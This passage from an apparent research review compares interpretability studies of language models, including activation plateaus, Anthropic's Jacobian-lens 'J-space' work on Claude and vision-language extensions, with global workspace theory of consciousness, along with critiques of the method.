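Another experiment is closer in design to the experiments on people because it changes a signal in small steps and measures the effect much later. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They recorded the residual stream at the last word after the first layer, calling it A for one prompt and B for the other. They then replaced it with a mixture, A + α(B − A), and ran the remaining layers.

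As α rose from 0 to 1, the result at the last layer hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the two prompts lay in different stable regions, where small changes have little effect. When the last words were similar, such as "mist" and "dust", the result changed at a nearly constant rate. In tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models showed almost no jump. Mixing the signals after the seventh layer instead of the first made the curve smoother, but it still had a clear jump.

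A small change near the boundary switches the model from one outcome to another, which resembles ignition, but the switch appears to be local. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large while holding the output of some components constant. Freezing the MLPs removed the flat stretches and the jump, while freezing the attention blocks made little difference. Since an MLP works on one position at a time, the switch does not seem to depend on sending information between positions.

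They also found that no single layer produced the jump. Each layer flattened the curve a little more on either side and made the middle steeper. A simple function can do the same. Suppose a layer receives a mixture α and passes on

f(α) = 3α² − 2α³

| Mixture at the start | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
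| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each layer moves the mixture towards the nearer end. The slope in the middle is 1.5 for one layer and multiplies across layers, reaching 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, after five. The result is close to all-or-none, although the model is a single number with no broadcast and no consumers.

Attention could produce a similar curve in another way. Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that softmax also has flat stretches. With two positions, a position's weight is 0.01 when its score is 5 below the other's, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.99 when its score is 5 above. Attention did not cause the jumps they measured, but because it could produce similar ones, a sharp transition alone is weak evidence about what caused it.

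Finlayson and colleagues found more evidence of local switching in three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They describe the stable regions as basins that attract nearby activity, meaning that later layers pull a slightly disturbed signal back towards a normal one. In some experiments, they removed the rest of the text except for a marker of its beginning. Attention then had almost nothing to bring in from elsewhere, but the patterns around normal activity were similar to those with the full text.

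Crossing into another basin can have a large effect on behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. Pushing the activity at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. The switch is abrupt and its effect lasts, but a single yes-or-no setting can do this without making any content widely available. The basal ganglia also have large effects on behaviour by releasing or blocking an action.

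Stable regions may exist to remove noise, which has little to do with a workspace. Language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and add noise to one another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models remove this noise while preserving the features. They pushed the residual stream in a direction associated with a concept, such as wealth or gender, or in a mixture of two such directions, and measured how far they could push it before the output changed sharply.

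If only the size of the push mattered, a mixture would have the same effect as a pure direction of the same size, and the exponent p in their equation would equal 2. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for concept directions and close to 2 for random ones. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally effective concept directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times as large as a pure direction to have the same effect. The difference is small but consistent with circuits that suppress noise and let recognised features through, similar to the way lateral inhibition in the eye sharpens edges.

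A jump would be good evidence of ignition only if it made a content available for several uses at once. Researchers could mix two contents in small steps, as Janiak and colleagues did, and test the model at each step on several tasks, such as naming the content, drawing a conclusion from it or following an instruction about it. If these abilities all appeared at the same mixture, the jump would look more like entry into a workspace. If each appeared at its own threshold, separate local contests would be the better explanation.

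## Competition for the proposed workspace in Claude

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have run part of this test on Claude, its language model. In their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they propose that a small set of internal directions, the J-space, acts as the model's workspace. They varied the mixture of two contents in small steps and, in separate experiments, tested whether several tasks could use the same content. Their evidence that Claude uses these contents flexibly is stronger than their evidence that the contents compete to enter the workspace.

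### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues started from report, the usual sign of conscious access in people. They looked for activity that disposes Claude to say a particular word, either now or later. Suppose we add a small amount to the residual stream at one layer and position. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change, so a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe it. The researchers computed this matrix for a thousand passages of 128 tokens each and averaged the results:

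J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position.

Averaging matters because a direction may promote a word in one text and not in others. Suppose pushing in one direction changes the score of "spider" by 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 in four passages, while pushing in another changes it by 3, −3, 1 and −1. The averages are 1 and 0. Only the first direction generally makes the model more likely to output "spider", although the second often has larger effects.

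Researchers read a layer with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which multiplies the layer's residual stream by J_ℓ and turns the result into word scores, as the model does after its last layer. The lens also gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce any activity. The J-space therefore includes only mixtures of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

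Researchers can also use the directions to swap one word for another. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. They replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", and Claude named rugby. In another test, they used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

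Gurnee and colleagues claim that J-space contents have the functional properties of conscious access. Claude can report them, bring them to mind when told to, reason with them and use them in different tasks, while much routine processing goes on without them. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary, also leaves that question open. Nor do the researchers claim to have found the full architecture of global workspace theory. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and any broadcast happens in one pass through the layers instead of through recurrent loops. They found some competition but consider it unclear whether it resembles ignition in the brain.

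### Blends of two countries

A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names, A and B:

blend = (1 − α) × embedding of B + α × embedding of A

They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and raised α from 0 to 1. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and measured how far the activity at the blended token had moved from the pattern for B towards the pattern for A.

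The researchers number layers by percentage of depth. In the early layers, the activity moved smoothly from one country's pattern to the other's as α increased. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the first pattern and then switched sharply to the second. Other measures, such as how long the same words stay at the top of the J-lens across tokens, also put the start of the workspace near layer 38. The workspace ends near layer 92, after which the activity mainly prepares the next token.

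This measurement used the whole residual stream. When the researchers separated the J-space part from the rest of the activity, both switched sharply, so the sharp switch is not special to the J-space. The J-space part did switch over a somewhat narrower range of α and became sharp at an earlier layer.

At the value of α where the two countries were most evenly balanced on average, most trials lay near the midpoint in early layers and near one country or the other in later layers. The split in later layers resembles the two groups of visibility ratings in the attentional blink, but there the same display produced different outcomes. Here the sentences differed, and each may have its own threshold. If the thresholds were spread evenly between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6, and each switch took up a range of 0.05, only a quarter of the sentences would be partway through the switch at α = 0.5. Two groups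 would then appear without any noise or self-sustaining activity.

The competition may also happen within a single position. The researchers introduced both countries at the same position and in the same format, and they measured the outcome there. Shinkle and Heimersheim found a similar jump in GPT-2 Large that depended on the MLPs, not on attention. Freezing each component in Claude would show whether its switch also happens within a single position.

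Masking experiments test whether a weak stimulus enters the workspace. This experiment tests which of two contents wins, as in binocular rivalry, because a blend always contains enough of some country for Claude to settle on. Rivalry can occur in visual cortex between patterns that nobody sees, so a clear winner would not by itself show that the contents were competing for a workspace.

### How much the J-space holds

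To estimate capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream from J-lens directions, adding one at a time until another direction improved the reconstruction no more than a random one would. In the workspace layers, they typically reached this point at about 25 directions. These directions explained at most a tenth of the variation in activity beyond what random directions could explain.

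Several of the 25 directions can belong to a single idea. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, its J-space contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave it lists of 80 words and counted how many of those words were present at each comma. They treated a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer.

| What Claude read | Words present in the J-space |
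|---|---|
| Unrelated words, all workspace layers together | about 6 of those read so far |
| Unrelated words, one layer | 1 or 2 of those read so far |
| Words from one category, all workspace layers together | nearly all 80, including words not yet read |

When Claude reads related words, the J-space seems to hold a topic that many words express together. A new topic quickly replaced the old one. When Claude read the names of eight animals and then colours, colour words dominated the J-space after a single colour, and most of the animals dropped out. Time alone does not explain this, because words stayed in the J-space long after Claude had read them if the category did not change.

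A ranking can create this appearance of competition by itself, because a top 25 always has 25 places. Suppose 25 animal words score 5, and 25 colour words rise from 1 to 6. Every animal word leaves the top 25, although its score has not changed. The researchers found that their main results did not depend on the exact cut-off, but any cut-off based on rank has this problem. The animal words may also fade because they are no longer relevant, whether or not anything replaces them.

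In the two-unit model described earlier, raising one unit's input directly lowers the other's activity. A comparable test in Claude would be to strengthen the direction for "red" while the text is still about animals. If the animal directions became weaker in absolute terms, not only in rank, the contents would be suppressing each other.

Losing a place in the J-space also matters less than losing a place in the brain's workspace. The J-space has separate contents at each token position, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention can retrieve earlier ones, so Claude could still look up the animals after the colours had replaced them. A page of text has hundreds of positions, which makes the J-space a series of limited stores that later positions can consult rather than a single one.

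### Two silent tasks at once

The best evidence of interference comes from an experiment in which Claude copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on two other things, which in one version were citrus fruits and farm animals. When one of these was among the top ten words at a token, the other was also among them 46% of the time. The figure was 53% in a control that compared separate prompts, each with only one of the instructions, so the two concepts hardly affected each other.

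In another version, Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits and silently work out 3² − 2. The fruit and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. They tended to alternate, with fruit at one token and "seven" at another. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence on 95% of trials when Claude had only the calculation to do, but on 72% when it also had to hold a concept in mind.

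If the J-space could hold only one content at a time, the two concepts should also have interfered with each other. Arithmetic needs several steps, and the conflict may arise where Claude carries out those steps rather than on entry to a shared store. Baars would call such interference local rather than central. Researchers could test this by pairing the sum with different kinds of multi-step task. If even tasks with no operations in common interfered, a central limit would be the better explanation.

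### Evidence of broadcast

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many processes can use the same content by replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space and asking Claude for the country's capital, language and continent. The same replacement changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each question, a single change would probably not have affected all three answers.

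The results were less consistent across other subjects. The researchers tried 192 replacements with countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 produced the answer that fitted the new item. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of 48 replacements worked for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space in a form that the J-lens misses.

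In the workspace layers, the weights of the next MLP also amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They did not similarly amplify the directions in which individual MLP neurons write their output.

The researchers also identified "broadcast heads", the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copied J-lens directions most strongly and accurately. They then inserted a concept into Claude's activity while it read a question that asked it to name the inserted thought. The rate of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09 when they switched off the broadcast heads, but did not fall when they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. The damage was fairly specific, since switching off the broadcast heads changed Claude's most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for the random heads.

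But naming an inserted concept needs only one route, from the question to the answer, so the result is better evidence that these heads relay J-space contents than that they send each content to many processes. Switching off the heads also made Claude's descriptions of experience somewhat flatter, which suggests a second use. A fuller test would take one content, such as France, and check whether switching off the heads impaired Claude's ability to name it, reason about it and follow an instruction about it.

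### What does not pass through the J-space

Global workspace theory predicts that routine processes can use information without broadcasting it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space. When they asked for the language of the passage, Claude answered French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

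Some content also enters the J-space only when a task requires it. Claude tracks the length of a line to decide where to break it, but no numbers appeared in its J-space while it was only continuing a text. When the researchers asked for the length of a 46-character line, numbers appeared, and changing the forties to sixties made Claude answer 65. The same change did not affect where Claude broke the line.

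These results resemble masked priming but avoid a problem with the human experiments, because the researchers could change a content directly without weakening the stimulus.

However, Gurnee and colleagues cannot say in advance which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the J-space whatever the experiments found. To test the prediction, researchers would need to classify tasks by some other measure, such as how often they occur in training, before changing the J-space.

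### Comparison with other selection circuits

The features used earlier to compare the basal ganglia, V1 and unseen stimuli can also be applied to the J-space.

| Feature | J-space in Claude |
|---|---|
| A single winner | between two blended names, but not in general |
| Limited capacity | yes, at each token position |
| Abrupt transition | yes, but also outside the J-space |
| Wide range of competitors | many subjects, all in the form of words |
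| Selects a content, not just a permission | yes |
| Many kinds of consumer | many kinds of question |
| Persists after the input ends | across tokens, perhaps through repeated retrieval |
| Use in new tasks | yes |
| Control by current goals | yes, but imperfect |

The J-space is strongest on the features that the other cases lacked, especially use in new tasks. Persistence is less certain. "Orange" stays in the J-space while Claude copies an unrelated sentence, but attention could be retrieving it from the instruction at every token. Blocking attention to the instruction halfway through the copying would show whether the content can persist without being retrieved again.

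Goals only partly control what enters the J-space, because mentioning a concept tends to bring it in. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence, but telling Claude not to think about it had little effect.

Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that admits contents to the J-space. The task clearly affects which contents enter. For example, "adjective" appeared when Claude had to name the part of speech of the next word, but not when it only had to predict the word. Some process must therefore select contents, but the contents need not compete. Many attention heads and MLPs could each add whatever is relevant without suppressing anything else, and the J-space could then serve as a workspace with little competition for entry.

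### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They think a conscious machine would need to make selected information globally available and to monitor itself, and that the J-space provides the first and shows early signs of the second. They conclude that Claude has many of the features that would suggest some degree of consciousness if consciousness depends only on computation.

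They also think ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They wrote their commentary while the research was still under way, and after their first draft they added the results on blended countries and double tasks, which persuaded them that the J-space has limited capacity, but not that its limits resemble those of the human workspace. They consider the near absence of self-sustaining activity a key difference from the human workspace, although successive layers can partly substitute for recurrence and each word Claude produces becomes input for the next.

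Their main proposal is to show a model an image at increasing contrast. If the J-space has ignition, activity in the earlier layers should rise steadily, while the content should switch on in the J-space at a threshold. They would also show images exactly at the threshold and check whether the outcomes across runs fall into two groups. A transformer normally computes the same activity from the same input, so the experimenters would have to add random variation, such as visual noise. The image test would be better than blending countries because the content could fail to enter the J-space at all.

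Dehaene and Naccache also suggest tests that psychologists use on people and animals. In the local-global test, someone hears a sequence such as AAAAB many times. After the fourth A, a listener would expect another A based on the last few sounds, but B based on the whole pattern. Brains can detect a break in the local pattern even during sleep or coma, but detecting a break in the whole pattern seems to require consciousness.

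Another test, trace conditioning, requires linking two events across a gap. For Claude, the researchers used word sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired Claude's performance when many words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. Longer gaps may simply be harder, so a good control would be an equally hard task without a gap.

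Claude has already taken another test, similar to the one in which volunteers must avoid a sequence they have learned. It read a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the "France" direction from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France. But when it had to name another country, it said France about five times as often as before. They found this effect across 63 such descriptions. Claude therefore needed the J-space content to avoid the answer, although other activity was enough to produce it.

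### Hoel's objection to the method

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, argues that the Jacobian lens makes the theory trivial, which is a version of the circularity objection described earlier. The lens finds activity that influences what Claude says, so it measures how reportable the activity is, and no experiment that also relies on reports could refute the theory.

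Hoel offers simpler descriptions of the main results. The apparent ignition may be the model settling on one reading of an ambiguous input, and the apparent broadcast may be later layers making more use of information that is easy to report. He also notes that the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle layer as though it were the last one, recovers much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the line between the workspace and the final output layers partly after seeing the results.

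Hoel's objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. The tenfold amplification is a weak test, because the J-lens picks directions with large average effects on later activity, and later layers are likely to amplify such directions. Replacing France with China is stronger evidence, because a direction that makes Claude more likely to say "China" would not necessarily make it say "Beijing" when asked for a capital. The avoidance test is even more surprising, because removing a direction that normally promotes "France" made Claude say "France" more often.

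These findings support a claim about access that could have turned out to be false, though not a claim about experience.

Hoel also doubts that the workspace layers are a general feature of language models. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens directions form three fairly distinct blocks of layers. Hoel cites another researcher's early analysis, based on Anthropic's code, that found no such sharp blocks in a range of open models, though he cautions that it was not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had already noted that the boundaries between blocks were more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers made the boundaries look sharper than they were.

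### Images that contain several objects

A larger comparison supports Hoel's doubt about the layers but shows similar functions across models. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the J-lens to nine vision-language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families, which answer questions about images. The J-lens directions changed noticeably between early and later layers in Qwen and DeepSeek but stayed similar through much of the network in Gemma. In all three families, though, answers became readable mainly in a range of layers that the researchers identified as the likely workspace.

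Their main experiment on selection used 100 photographs, each with three chosen objects. They asked one question about each object without naming any of the objects. A model succeeded only if the right object's name outranked the other two for all three questions at the same layer. If the question made no difference, the same object would come first every time and the model would fail. In Qwen3-VL-8B, success was close to zero in early layers and rose sharply in the likely workspace. It rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the questions alone could not explain the result.

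This resembles biased competition in visual cortex. In one example, a question about the object on the left raised "cup" above "book" and also made the cup's colour, blue, easier to read, although nobody had asked about colour. But the measure again depends on rank, so the question may have strengthened "cup" without weakening "book".

Huang and Wang also tested whether the models' answers depended on the contents that the lens found. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B national flags and asked for each country's capital. Transferring the activity for the country, along up to 35 directions, into a run with only a grey image restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases. They also did the reverse, replacing that activity in a run with the real flag. The activity was both sufficient to restore the answer and necessary for the original answer in only 15% of cases.

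Replacing these directions should have disrupted far more answers if every answer had to pass through a narrow workspace and the directions captured its contents. Either the lens misses part of the workspace, or the model can compute the capital outside it. Across the nine models, the larger ones in each family depended less on the selected directions.

Huang and Wang describe another result that supports the same conclusion. Kawada and Kellis compared runs in which Llama and Qwen models accepted an answer supplied to them with runs in which they did not. Swapping the part of the activity that the J-lens could reconstruct did not change how often the models accepted the answer, while swapping the rest made them accept it less often. Acceptance in these models therefore depended on activity outside the J-space, even though deciding whether to believe a supplied answer seems like the kind of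 flexible judgement that a workspace should support.
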